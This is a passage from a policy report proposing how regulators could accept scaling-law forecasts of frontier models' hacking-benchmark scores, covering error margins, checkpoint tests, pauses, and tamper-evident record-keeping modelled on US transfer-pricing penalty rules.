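Extrapolation also magnifies small measurement errors. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows how an error at one scale affects the extrapolated value when the runs are evenly spaced in the logarithm of compute. In the invented example, extrapolation multiplies any error in the log-odds of the largest of the smaller runs by 1.83. If that model had scored 33% instead of 31%, a difference of two tasks on a 100-task benchmark, the central forecast would be 68% and the 95% bound 78%.

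Training each smaller model several times, with different random starting conditions, reduces this kind of error. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) forecast GSM8K scores for the largest of the Marin models. Its average error was 3.3 points with several runs at most compute levels, and 10.2 points with one run at each level. Extra runs take little compute compared with the planned run; three at each of the example's compute levels would use about 3% as much.

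### Where the margin should come from

The hypothetical developer's three points lie almost exactly on the line, so the textbook formula for a straight-line forecast would give a standard error of about 0.035. That is a ninth of the assumed figure and much too small. The formula assumes that the line is the right equation and that it continues unchanged for another factor of 100, and most of the uncertainty is about whether those assumptions hold. Bootstrapping, which refits the line to random resamples of the runs, also understates the uncertainty when it measures only uncertainty about the line and ignores how far a new run may fall from it.

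A procedure should instead take the margin from backtests, which check a forecasting method against past cases whose outcomes are known. Bryant and Liu suggest conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval from the errors on runs left out of the fit. The backtests have to extrapolate as far as the forecast does. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows how uncertainty in the exponent makes the forecast's error grow with the logarithm of the distance from the smaller runs, so errors at ten times the compute are not enough to estimate errors at a hundred times.

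Published intervals have been fairly accurate. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) constructed 95% intervals for scores on public leaderboards, and nearly all of them contained the observed score. The intervals were wide on two of the benchmarks, and most of the width generally came from real variation between models. Additional smaller training runs would reduce uncertainty about the curve but not that variation. The 80% intervals from Hu and colleagues' network contained 77.6% of the scores.

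The choice between 95% and 99% is partly about who bears the burden of mistakes. A 99% bound lets fewer dangerous models through without precautions and imposes the duties on more harmless ones. It is also much harder to check. Among 30 past forecasts whose models were all exactly at the limit, a certifier would expect 1.5 misses with a sound 95% bound and 0.3 with a sound 99% bound, so a record with no misses would be weak evidence that the 99% figure was right. A regulator that wants more caution may do better to keep the 95% bound and require it to fall an openly arbitrary distance below the trigger, say below 70%.

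### Conditions for relying on the forecast

Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, to predict the score of the one trained with the most compute, about 2 × 10^22 operations. They repeated the forecast with progressively larger models in the fit. On GSM8K, forecasts became reliable once the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it needed at least about a thirtieth.

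The largest of the invented developer's smaller runs, at 10^25, is exactly two orders of magnitude below the planned run, so it only just qualifies. Even a "reliable" extrapolation had an error of about 10% in the negative logarithm of the pass rate, or about three percentage points either way at a forecast of 64%. The evidence also comes from a single family of fairly weak models, tested on 128 problems from each of two math benchmarks. On the harder benchmark, some of the fitted values stabilized over three orders of magnitude and others over only one. A limit of two orders of magnitude is a sensible first rule, but a certifier should check it on the benchmark named in the law.

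Extrapolating a scaling law requires a regular trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge. The experimental set-up also mattered. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a smooth curve in another that used a different number of answer choices.

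The chance that a forecast of a hacking score will work may differ from 39%. Lourie and colleagues required a close fit to one simple form and counted an S-shaped jump as a failure, although some forecasting equations allow for one. Schaeffer and colleagues note that none of the 46 tasks asked the model for an open-ended answer, as a hacking task does. But the finding does show that a regulator can't assume a benchmark scales predictably because a similar one did. Since the regulator chooses the benchmark, it can test several candidates and write one with a regular trend into the law, provided that benchmark still measures the danger the law addresses.

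Some of the smaller models must score above the floor, because almost any curve will fit scores that are all close to zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues report that a standard curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted close to 100% on a set of competition math problems for a model that scored 12%. That error was on the safe side because it overestimated capability. A curve fitted to Marin runs of up to 10^20 operations made the more dangerous error of underestimating, predicting a GSM8K score for the 10^23-operation model that was 13 points below the true score of 25.9%.

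Their solution is to give the models hints, such as part of a worked solution, so that even weak models get some problems right. They fit one equation to both compute and the amount of help, then set the help to zero. This cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across the model families and benchmarks they studied. For hacking tasks, a hint could be the first few steps of a successful attack. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest this kind of hint for multi-step tasks but did not test it, so for now a procedure should accept hinted forecasts only with backtests on the benchmark in question. The invented developer's models score between 10% and 31%, so they do not need hints.

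The smaller runs used for a forecast should be trained the same way as the planned model, including the last stages of training. Krajewski and colleagues trained some of their models only on general web text, and those models scored at chance on code and math regardless of compute. A forecast of hacking ability could similarly be too low if the smaller runs' training data had a smaller share of code than the planned model's.

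A related problem is that most scaling studies stop before post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant or agent. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 5,000 existing models and some 2,000 they tested themselves, covering many kinds of post-training. They estimated the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute should stay under, rather than the average score. Raw models were close to this boundary on a test of knowledge but well below it on math and on following instructions. A developer that forecasts from raw models could therefore miss much of what the finished model can do. The procedure should require developers to give the smaller models the same post-training they plan for the large one.

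This kind of boundary resembles the upper bound that a safe harbor needs. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models under the boundary stayed within two points of the intended 98%. That is good, though a two-point difference could mean that 4% of models exceed the boundary instead of 2%. On the hardest math problems, the boundary kept rising, from about 3% to 94% for a model with 13 billion parameters over the period they studied, so any such boundary needs regular updating.

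A larger obstacle to using the boundary as the forecast itself is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately tested it only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already reached. Their results do not show that it holds for a far larger run. The boundary works better as a check on the smaller models. If other developers' models reach 40% on the hacking benchmark with 10^25 operations and the invented developer's model reaches 31%, the developer should have to explain the gap, since weak post-training or elicitation would make its forecast too low.

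### What to do when a condition fails

The procedure should state in advance the consequence of failing each condition. The two main options are requiring a wider margin and refusing protection.

A wider margin makes sense if backtests have measured how much forecast errors grow with the distance extrapolated. Suppose errors are 50% larger at three orders of magnitude than at two. A developer whose largest smaller run is a thousandth of the planned one could then use a standard error of 0.45 instead of 0.3. With the invented developer's central forecast of 64%, the 95% bound would be 79% and the duties would apply. The developer could accept them, or pay for a run of 10^26 operations, a tenth of the planned compute, and make a better forecast. The wider margin therefore gives it a reason to gather more evidence, which refusing the forecast outright would not.

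Refusal is better where nobody has a sound way to estimate the error. This applies to benchmarks on which scores rise and fall with scale, smaller models that all score near zero without a tested system of hints, and training recipes that changed substantially after the smaller runs. In these cases, a doubled standard error would be no better supported than the original, though it would look more cautious.

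A developer that is refused protection can still train its model, either by taking on the duties first or by risking the fine. To make that choice, it needs to know whether it qualifies for protection before it commits the compute. The conditions for protection should therefore be ones it can check before training, and the forecast statement should record the result of each check.

Strict conditions will exclude some careful developers from the safe harbor, especially those with an unusual design or no recent models of their own to build on. They also favor large companies, which can afford larger training runs to extrapolate from. Looser conditions would expose the public to more risk from inaccurate forecasts. A regulator could help small developers by paying for backtests and publishing the results, so that each company does not have to establish the same margins alone.

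## Testing smaller runs and intermediate checkpoints

Careful tests of the smaller runs give the developer better scores for fitting the curve. The curve predicts only what a typical run would do with more compute. A later test of an intermediate checkpoint, a saved copy of the model taken partway through training, shows whether the actual run is following the curve. It also shortens the extrapolation. In the invented example, the developer first forecasts from 10^25 operations to 10^27, a factor of 100. A forecast made 40% of the way through the run extrapolates by a factor of only 2.5.

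### Making the smaller runs comparable

The procedure should be strictest about training data. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same capabilities once they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments* found this pattern on several easy benchmarks but warns that it doesn't hold when the data changes. A developer that plans to train on a new mix of data therefore can't reuse last year's models as its smaller runs, however similar their design.

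The same researchers also tested a change of architecture by comparing two places to put a language model's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. They trained both versions at three sizes, up to 134 million parameters, and one version did better across that range. Their prediction for larger models depended on whether they let each version's loss curve level off at its own minimum. When they did, the other version eventually appeared to do better. After a change of architecture, some of the new smaller runs should therefore be fairly large.

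They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. Their main finding was that accuracy depended on how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations, no scaling law was visible. One emerged with 64 and became accurate with 256. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million.

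Uneven tuning can distort a forecast in either direction. Suppose the invented developer had tuned its smallest model better, and it scored 12% instead of 10%. The fitted line would be flatter, and the central forecast for the finished model would fall from 64% to 59%. A developer could therefore lower its forecast by tuning its smallest models more carefully than its largest ones, without breaking any rule about data or architecture. To prevent this, the procedure should fix the number of combinations of settings to try at each model size.

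That number cannot be 256 everywhere. At 10^25 operations each, 256 runs would take more than twice as much compute as the planned run. The researchers estimate that the expected error from imperfect tuning shrinks in proportion to

M^(−2/γ)

where M is the number of random combinations tried and γ is the number of settings that effectively matter. If γ is 4, trying four times as many combinations halves the error. If γ is 1, which is where it ended up in their larger models, the error falls to a sixteenth. That suggests searching widely at small sizes and only a little at large ones. But even their largest model was tiny compared with one trained on 10^23 operations, so a certifier should ask for evidence that the invented developer's models really are easy to tune.

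When eliciting capabilities, developers should also give each smaller model the same tools, number of attempts, and hours of prompt work that the finished model will get. They should adapt the prompts to each model rather than copy them word for word, since a prompt that suits a large model may confuse a small one.

Where the smaller models score near zero, testers can use precursor tasks, which are easier tasks that a model must be able to do before it can do the hard ones. For hacking, these might be finding a flaw in a short program, or writing an attack on a flaw the tester has pointed out. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each. If that chance is 40%, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. At 70% per step the figure is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. A developer that tests only whole attacks would see almost no success and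 then a sudden jump, even if the model had been improving steadily at each step.

Real attacks are messier than this, because a model can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. The developer should have to backtest any method of converting results on individual steps into predictions about whole attacks before using it in a forecast. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses precursor tasks more cautiously. If a model fails a task that seems necessary for a dangerous capability, even after testers have fine-tuned it and given it the best available tools, it very likely lacks that capability. But this failure is poor evidence about a model with a hundred times the compute, unless the developer also has a trend for performance on the precursor task.

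### Setting and correcting the checkpoint tests

The developer should name its test points before the run starts. Otherwise, it could test early, when scores are low, and skip the later tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), another template, includes light tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training and before the model gets new tools. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. METR leaves it to developers to justify the interval.

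The hypothetical developer could test at 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the planned compute, where its curve implies scores of about 47%, 53%, 58% and 63%. Early tests are less informative because much of the run is still to come, but a warning at 80% leaves little time to build protection against theft. More test points also mean more false alarms. If a harmless model had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each of the four points, it would have a 19% chance of at least one. Allowing repeat tests is reasonable if the developer must average all the results, because otherwise it could keep testing until a score came out low enough.

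A checkpoint from the middle of a training run usually understates what the model has learned, because developers typically lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss drops when they do. The effect is large enough to matter for forecasts. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, lowering the learning rate cut the scaling law's mean squared error on the test models by 98%. That result is about fitting curves and does not provide a correction for a single checkpoint.

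The most direct correction is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy a little further while lowering its learning rate, and test the copy. This takes extra compute, but the main run can continue in the meantime. The developer could use less compute by measuring how much the same step raised the smaller runs' scores and adding that gain to the checkpoint's score. This assumes that the gain is the same at a much larger size, so the procedure should list testing the copy as the preferred method.

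Even after this correction, the checkpoint has more parameters and has seen less data than the model the developer would have built with 40% of the compute. Comparing it with a curve fitted to finished models is therefore approximate, and the developer should use its own past runs to check how far corrected checkpoints usually fall from the curve.

Post-training causes a bigger problem. Much of an AI agent's skill may come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If the last third of a run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, the tests at 10%, 20% and 40% will all happen before it starts. A model that hasn't yet practiced using a command line may score badly on a hacking benchmark and then improve quickly later in the run.

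One remedy is to give a copy of each checkpoint a short version of the planned post-training, with the planned tools, and then add an allowance for the gain from the rest. The developer can estimate this allowance by testing the smaller runs after both the short version and the full one. Larger models may gain more from reinforcement learning than smaller ones, so the allowance needs its own margin of error. The reinforcement-learning stage should also have its own test points, because the developer can then measure the gain directly.

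### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

Forecasts from the early part of a run can be accurate, at least for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. It makes forecasts from a model's benchmark scores so far, the compute between checkpoints, and the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Its forecasts were off by about two points on average.

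The errors ranged from half a point on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, to more than five points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a version of the network that used only the scores had an error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the full network. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit by extending the trend in its own checkpoint scores.

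A certifier should be careful about accepting the network for a safe harbor. The largest model in the tests had 12 billion parameters, and the tests did not cover reinforcement learning. The highest percentile the network predicts for a model's score is the 90th, so it does not directly supply a 95% bound. The network could become part of an approved procedure after backtests on larger models and on the hacking benchmark itself. Forecasts of a reinforcement-learning run would need separate backtests on earlier reinforcement-learning runs.

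### What developers do now

Several developers already test models during training, though few have committed to a fixed interval. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve companies' policies covered the timing of tests. The table combines some of METR's findings with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, all from 2026.

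| Developer | Stated timing of tests or reports |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Tests during pre-training, after it and before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Amazon | Ongoing tests, including during training |
| Naver | Tests every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Meta | First tests on an early checkpoint, with more if the results warrant them |
| Google | Tests on "various checkpoints", before and after deployment |
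| Anthropic | Risk reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Risk assessment "may take place" during development; tests before deployment |

Much of this wording would be hard to enforce. Testing "various checkpoints", for example, could mean running two tests or twenty. The EU's Code of Practice is a little stricter because it requires signatories to run light tests at set trigger points, but they choose the points themselves and may define them by time, compute or stage of development.

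Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers for testing. Its first policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even mid-run. The main sections of the version that took effect in July 2026 set no interval for tests during training. Anthropic now commits to analyzing an internal model within 30 days of deciding that it poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. The company says AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This concern also applies to approved procedures, but less so where the law has already named the benchmark.

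Forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold are less common than tests. Signatories of the EU code estimate when they will exceed their next risk tier. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, which amounts to a forecast over one testing interval. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, the company's forecasts help determine whether it must assess a checkpoint during development. METR's template for less advanced developers goes furthest. Every three to six months, the company gives an outside auditor its scaling laws or its estimates of when it will pass each threshold. None of these arrangements produces a numerical upper bound for a particular run.

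OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching that level.

### When a checkpoint contradicts the forecast

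At the 40% point, the invented developer copies its model, lowers the copy's learning rate, gives it the short post-training and tests it. After the allowance for later reinforcement learning, the score is 68%, ten points above the curve. The procedure tells the developer to carry the gap forward in log-odds:

| | Log-odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Curve at 40% of the run | 0.31 | 58% |
| Checkpoint | 0.75 | 68% |
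| Gap | 0.44 | |
| Curve at the end of the run | 0.59 | 64% |
| Revised forecast (curve plus gap) | 1.03 | 74% |

The new central forecast is just below the 75% trigger, but with the original standard error of 0.3, the upper 95% bound is 82%. The standard error should be smaller now that the developer is forecasting less far ahead, but even if backtests justified halving it, the bound would still be 78%. Bringing the bound back under 75% would require a standard error of about 0.04, and a single extra success on a 100-task benchmark changes the checkpoint's log-odds by more than that.

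Carrying the whole gap forward is only one possible rule. The model may just have learned the same things earlier than the smaller runs did, in which case the gap will shrink. Or it may be improving faster than they did. If its log-odds keep rising as steeply as they have between the 10^25 run and the checkpoint, it will finish at about 76%. Backtests should determine which rule the procedure adopts. The procedure has to set that rule before the run, for the same reason that it has to set the equation for the original forecast.

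The developer can then calculate in advance which scores would require it to revise its forecast. With a standard error of 0.15 at this test point, a checkpoint score of 63% would leave the bound under the trigger and a score of 64% would not. If the standard error were still 0.3, almost any score above the curve would push the bound over the trigger, because the original bound of 74.7% was already so close to it. A developer that files a forecast this close to the trigger should expect to revise it, and would be wise to start preparing for the duties before the run begins.

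Revising a forecast upwards should be easier than revising it downwards. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better methods. A high checkpoint score is therefore strong evidence of capability, but a low one may only reflect a weak test. Developers would have an incentive to test badly if a low score could cancel duties that already applied.

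### Notice, and whether to pause

Once the checkpoint result is in, the developer knows that its filed forecast no longer meets the procedure's standard. The safe harbor is meant to cover honest mistakes, and protecting the developer whatever it did next would let it ignore evidence. Protection should therefore depend on promptly notifying the regulator. A developer that does so would keep its protection for the part of the run it completed under the old forecast, and take on the duties from then on. A developer would lose protection if it stayed silent and the finished model reached the trigger.

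The deadline has to be short, perhaps three working days. The EU's two weeks for notifying the Commission may suit a compute estimate made before a run, but once a run is under way, a developer could complete much of the remaining training in that time. The deadline should run from when the test produces a score, not from when managers accept it. A separate deadline for completing each scheduled test would stop a developer from leaving a checkpoint untested until the run was over.

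A duty to give notice makes checkpoint tests more burdensome, and some developers will argue that it punishes them for testing. However, the test points are fixed, so a developer that skips one loses its protection. A developer could still run a deliberately weak test. This is more likely if a high score has harsh consequences, which is a reason not to make them harsher than safety requires.

A mandatory pause would be the harshest consequence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a recent example of what a pause involves. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. On 18 August its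 largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and tests first. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure.

Continuing under safeguards also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it watches when models run during training and tests. That is substantial, but a developer may well prefer paying it to leaving a whole training run idle. Anthropic raises a broader objection to pausing, that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This objection is weaker when a law binds all the developers in a market, though foreign competitors may still pull ahead.

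The case for pausing is that theft cannot be undone. If the duties include protection against skilled thieves, a developer that has not yet built that protection would be continuing without it, even though the duties are in force. The developer should therefore have to stop unless it can show that the protections are working.

The developer need not stop immediately, because the checkpoint is still below the trigger. With the smaller standard error of 0.15, the upper bound for the unfinished model itself reaches 75% at about 55% of the planned compute. The regulator could let the developer keep training up to that point while putting the protections in place, and require a pause there if they are not ready. METR's template has a similar grace period, under which the developer halts if it cannot confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its evaluation. A compute limit is safer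 than a time limit because a developer with more chips could finish the model before the deadline.

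## Keeping records that can support a claim

To claim protection for following a method, a developer needs records it made before it knew the result. Once the finished model has scored 78%, for example, the developer can pick the runs and equations that let it construct what looks like a careful forecast of that score.

In the invented example, three plausible equations fitted to the same scores gave central forecasts from 51% to 64%. A developer can shift the forecast just as effectively by choosing which runs to report. Suppose it had trained two models at 10^25 operations, which scored 31% and 35%, and the procedure required it to average them. The average of 33% would have put the 95% upper bound at 78%, above the trigger. If the developer reports only the model that scored 31%, the bound is 74.7% and the file shows no sign of the omission.

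Early records also help an honest developer, because the engineer who dropped a run may have left by the time a regulator asks why.

### The transfer-pricing rule

US tax law has offered protection on similar terms since 1993. When one subsidiary of a multinational sells to another, the group can set a price that moves profit to a low-tax country. Section 482 of the Internal Revenue Code lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adjust this "transfer price" to the arm's-length price, which is what unrelated companies would have agreed to. The company then owes the unpaid tax and, if the error was large, a penalty.

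The U.S. Code (2021) sets the basic thresholds, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions between persons described in section 482* (2002) gives the rates and the higher thresholds:

| What the IRS compares | Penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax | Penalty of 40% of the underpaid tax |
|---|---|---|
| The price in one transaction | At least double the correct price, or at most half | At least four times the correct price, or at most a quarter |
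| The net increase in the year's taxable income | More than $5 million or 10% of gross receipts, whichever is less | More than $20 million or 20% of gross receipts, whichever is less |

A company avoids the penalty on the yearly total if it meets three conditions. It must have set the price by reasonably applying a method specified in the regulations. It must have had documents showing this when it filed its tax return, and it must hand them over within 30 days of a request. Meeting these conditions also protects it from the single-transaction penalty.

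The regulations give an example of a company with $75 million in receipts whose taxable income the IRS raises by $20 million, in adjustments of $9 million, $9 million and $2 million. The company has good documents for the two larger adjustments, so they don't count toward the $5 million penalty threshold. The remaining $2 million is below the threshold, so the company pays no penalty on the yearly total, but it still owes the tax on all $20 million. A narrow safe harbor for forecasts would likewise remove a developer's fine but not its duties.

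A company uses a method reasonably only if it had good grounds to think the method was the most reliable one for the available data. It has to consider the other specified methods and search for data, though it may weigh the cost of searching against the likely benefit. Arbitrarily picking a price from the extreme end of the range counts against the company. It can use its own method if it documents why none of the specified ones was likely to be reliable. Companies can also agree on a method with the IRS in advance.

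Until 2025, no court had examined whether a company's documents were good enough for this defense, according to *The historic shift in transfer pricing penalty enforcement*, an article in The Tax Adviser by contributors from the accounting firm KPMG. In *Perrigo v. USA* (2025), the government disputed only whether a drug company had used its pricing method reasonably, arguing that the method had left the company's US business underpaid. The federal court in Michigan replied that this argument "carries little weight because this whole inquiry will only arise" after some such pricing failure.

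The same reasoning applies to forecasts. Every claim under the safe harbor will begin with a forecast that turned out wrong, so a wrong forecast alone can't show that the method was careless. The ruling is weak authority, however, because the court had already rejected the government's main case and only assumed that these penalties could apply. The government appealed in March 2026, according to Law360's *Perrigo Company v. United States of America*.

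### How good the tax files were

The best evidence on the quality of these files is an old study requested by a Senate committee, the IRS's *Effectiveness of Internal Revenue Code Section 6662(e)* (2001). IRS staff reviewed the files of 25 multinationals already under audit and rated four excellent, six good, nine moderate and six poor. They did not try to judge whether each file would have defeated a penalty.

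Most companies explained which pricing method they had chosen and which they had rejected, but in most cases the description of the comparable companies used to support the price was incomplete or missing. A forecasting file with the same fault would include the equation but omit some of the smaller training runs used to support the forecast.

Some files were late or outdated. One company wrote its file for 1995 in 1998. Another submitted a 1995 study for the next three tax years without updating it. A few files contained all the required documents but seemed written to justify prices the companies had already picked.

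Even so, almost all the IRS's examiners agreed that the files saved them time, and several teams saw quality improve from one audit to the next. That improvement may not have lasted. The IRS's *Transfer pricing documentation best practices frequently asked questions (FAQs)* mentions that the agency's advisory council reported in 2018 that some practitioners thought quality had declined.

The same guidance describes a hypothetical company whose tax department finds no comparable royalty agreements, although its legal department has a list of hundreds that nobody asked for. A similar gap could easily arise at an AI company if the forecasting team never asks other teams what they have trained.

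Weak enforcement may explain some of the poor files. A 2019 report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, *Few Accuracy-Related Penalties Are Proposed in Large Business Examinations*, found that IRS examiners proposed few of these penalties in audits of large businesses, and that those they did propose generally failed on appeal. That finding covers more than transfer pricing, but the KPMG contributors also recall that until the late 2010s examiners almost never sought a transfer-pricing penalty from a company that had a file. In 2018 the IRS told its staff to consider penalties whenever an adjustment passed the thresholds, and examiners now routinely seek them and argue that the file was inadequate.

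KPMG advises companies on these matters, so its contributors' complaint that examiners dismiss good files is not neutral. Still, a forecasting regulator can learn from both periods. If it accepts any file, it will get some poor ones, but if it can dispute every file on general grounds of reasonableness, developers lose the certainty a safe harbor is supposed to give them. The tax rules leave a lot to judgement because businesses differ so much, but a forecasting procedure can be more specific about what goes in the file.

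### What a forecasting file needs

A forecasting file also has to be more complete than a tax file, because the regulator has much less to compare it with. The IRS can often compare a price with many transactions between unrelated companies, although according to its guidance, close comparisons sometimes do not exist. There are few frontier training runs, and developers keep most of the details private. A regulator has little basis for saying that 31% is a suspiciously low score for a model trained with 10^25 operations, and repeating a run of that size would be expensive. It therefore has to rely on the developer's evidence, which must be good enough for someone else to redo the forecast.

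The tax deadline would also be too late. A company files its return after the tax year has ended, when it already knows its profits. A developer should have to complete its file before training starts and then add to it during the run. The file should contain:

- The version of the approved procedure and of the benchmark.
- Every smaller run, including those that crashed or that the developer discarded, with its compute, training recipe, score and the reason for leaving it out.
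- The code and data for the fit, with the software versions, so that another person can run it and get the same 64% and 74.7%.
- The elicitation settings for each model: the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the hours that staff spent improving them, along with the raw test logs.
- Any other forecasts that staff made for the same model, especially those that disagreed with the official one.
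- Checkpoint results and revised forecasts, added as the run produces them.
- Every departure from the procedure, with its date and the reason for it.
- The names and dated signatures of those who ran the tests, fitted the curve and approved the forecast.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 offers a good standard for test records. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them.

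Discarded runs are the hardest item to check, since a missing run leaves no gap in the file. The procedure could require the developer to register each smaller run before starting it and allow only registered runs in the fit. A developer could still try a run in secret and register a repeat only if it liked the score. Computing bills would probably expose a hidden run of 10^25 operations, which uses 1% as much compute as the planned run. A run of 10^23 uses only 0.01% and could easily go unnoticed among other experiments, yet a slightly better score from the smallest model can lower the central forecast by five points. To detect hidden runs this small, the regulator has to depend partly on staff who are willing to report them.

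If an engineer predicted a score of 80% a week before the developer filed a different forecast, the regulator should know. But if such a prediction can defeat a safe harbor claim, managers will discourage people from writing one down, or will have it sent through the company's lawyers. The Tax Adviser reports that, similarly, before the penalty rules on transfer pricing, many companies either wrote nothing about how they set their transfer prices or kept their analysis in legally privileged memos that the IRS could not obtain.

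One solution is to make dissent routine by having two or three named employees write down their own forecasts before seeing the official one. A high forecast would not cancel the developer's protection, but the developer would have to answer it in writing before training. An engineer might give a high forecast, for example, after noticing that the planned run trains on much more code than the smaller runs did.

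The developer should record departures from the approved procedure when they happen, even if they seem harmless. For example, a test server might fail and leave one model with 98 tasks instead of 100. The tax regulations let the IRS excuse a minor or inadvertent failure to provide documents if the company tried in good faith to comply and promptly fixed the problem. It seems sensible to treat gaps in a developer's file similarly, because otherwise the developer could lose its protection over a missing log that had no effect on the forecast.

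### Proving when the file existed

A date typed on a document proves little, since anyone can type an earlier one. The developer could instead establish the date by sending the regulator a cryptographic hash of the file before training. Sending the whole file would also work, but it would put a lot of sensitive material in one more place.

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. One common function, SHA-256, produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit in the file gives a very different one. Nobody has published a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to make another file with the same string.

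In the invented example, the developer packs its file into a single archive the day before training, calculates the archive's hash and sends only the 64-character hash to the regulator, which records the date. A year later, the finished model scores 78%. The developer hands over the archive, and the regulator calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the archive existed in exactly this form before training began, because deleting a run or changing a score since then would have changed the hash.

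This method has several weaknesses:

- It does not show that the contents are true. A false score stays false after hashing.
- A developer could file ten hashes for ten different forecasts and later produce the most convenient file. The regulator should therefore accept only one opening hash for each training run.
- An outsider could guess the contents of a very short file. If it held only a whole-number percentage, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.
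- The hash cannot restore a lost file.

During training, the developer can log each checkpoint result in an entry that includes the hash of the previous entry, and send the regulator the latest hash each time. Changing an old entry would then change every later hash, so the hashes would no longer match the regulator's copies.

A sealed deposit protects against lost files. The developer gives an encrypted copy to an independent custodian, which records the date and releases the copy only in stated circumstances, such as a forecast miss. A third party should also hold a copy of the key, so that a thief at the custodian can't read the file and the developer can't block access by claiming to have lost the key. A deposit also preserves evidence of deliberate cheating. With a hash alone, a developer could destroy the incriminating file, give up the safe harbor and pay only the ordinary fine.

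The deposit costs more and creates another target for thieves, but it seems worth having for the code, scores and logs, which take up little space. The smaller models should stay on the developer's servers, with their hashes in the file so that a regulator can later confirm it is testing the right ones.

### Who sees the file, and for how long

Competitors would want the training recipe in the file, and criminals would want the prompts and tools that make a model better at hacking. If the benchmark tasks leaked, developers might train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would no longer reliably measure capability.

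State laws on frontier AI already address a milder version of this problem. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, requires developers to publish safety information. They can redact it where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that developers must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 813, as GovBuddy reproduces it, applies nearly the same rule to the annual reports of California's AI verifiers.

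Regulators see more than the public does. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to send the state's financial regulator summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months (Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). California's SB 53 requires developers to send similar summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential (California Legislature analysis). The office limits access to staff who need to know (PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*).

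Summaries are not enough for a safe harbor, because nobody can redo a statistical fit from a summary. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety protocols and audit reports on request, while exempting those documents from public-records requests. A forecasting law should do the same, because a developer asking to be excused from a fine has a weak case for hiding part of its method from the regulator.

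The regulator doesn't need to hold all of these records. The tax rules divide a file into principal documents, which explain the analysis, and background documents, which support it and which the IRS has to request separately. Before training, a developer could likewise send the regulator the signed forecast, the list of runs and the fit. The regulator's staff could read the prompts, recipes and raw logs at the developer's offices, and use the hashes to check that these were the originals. The public version could omit the recipe but should still give the forecast, the number of smaller runs and how many of them the developer discarded.

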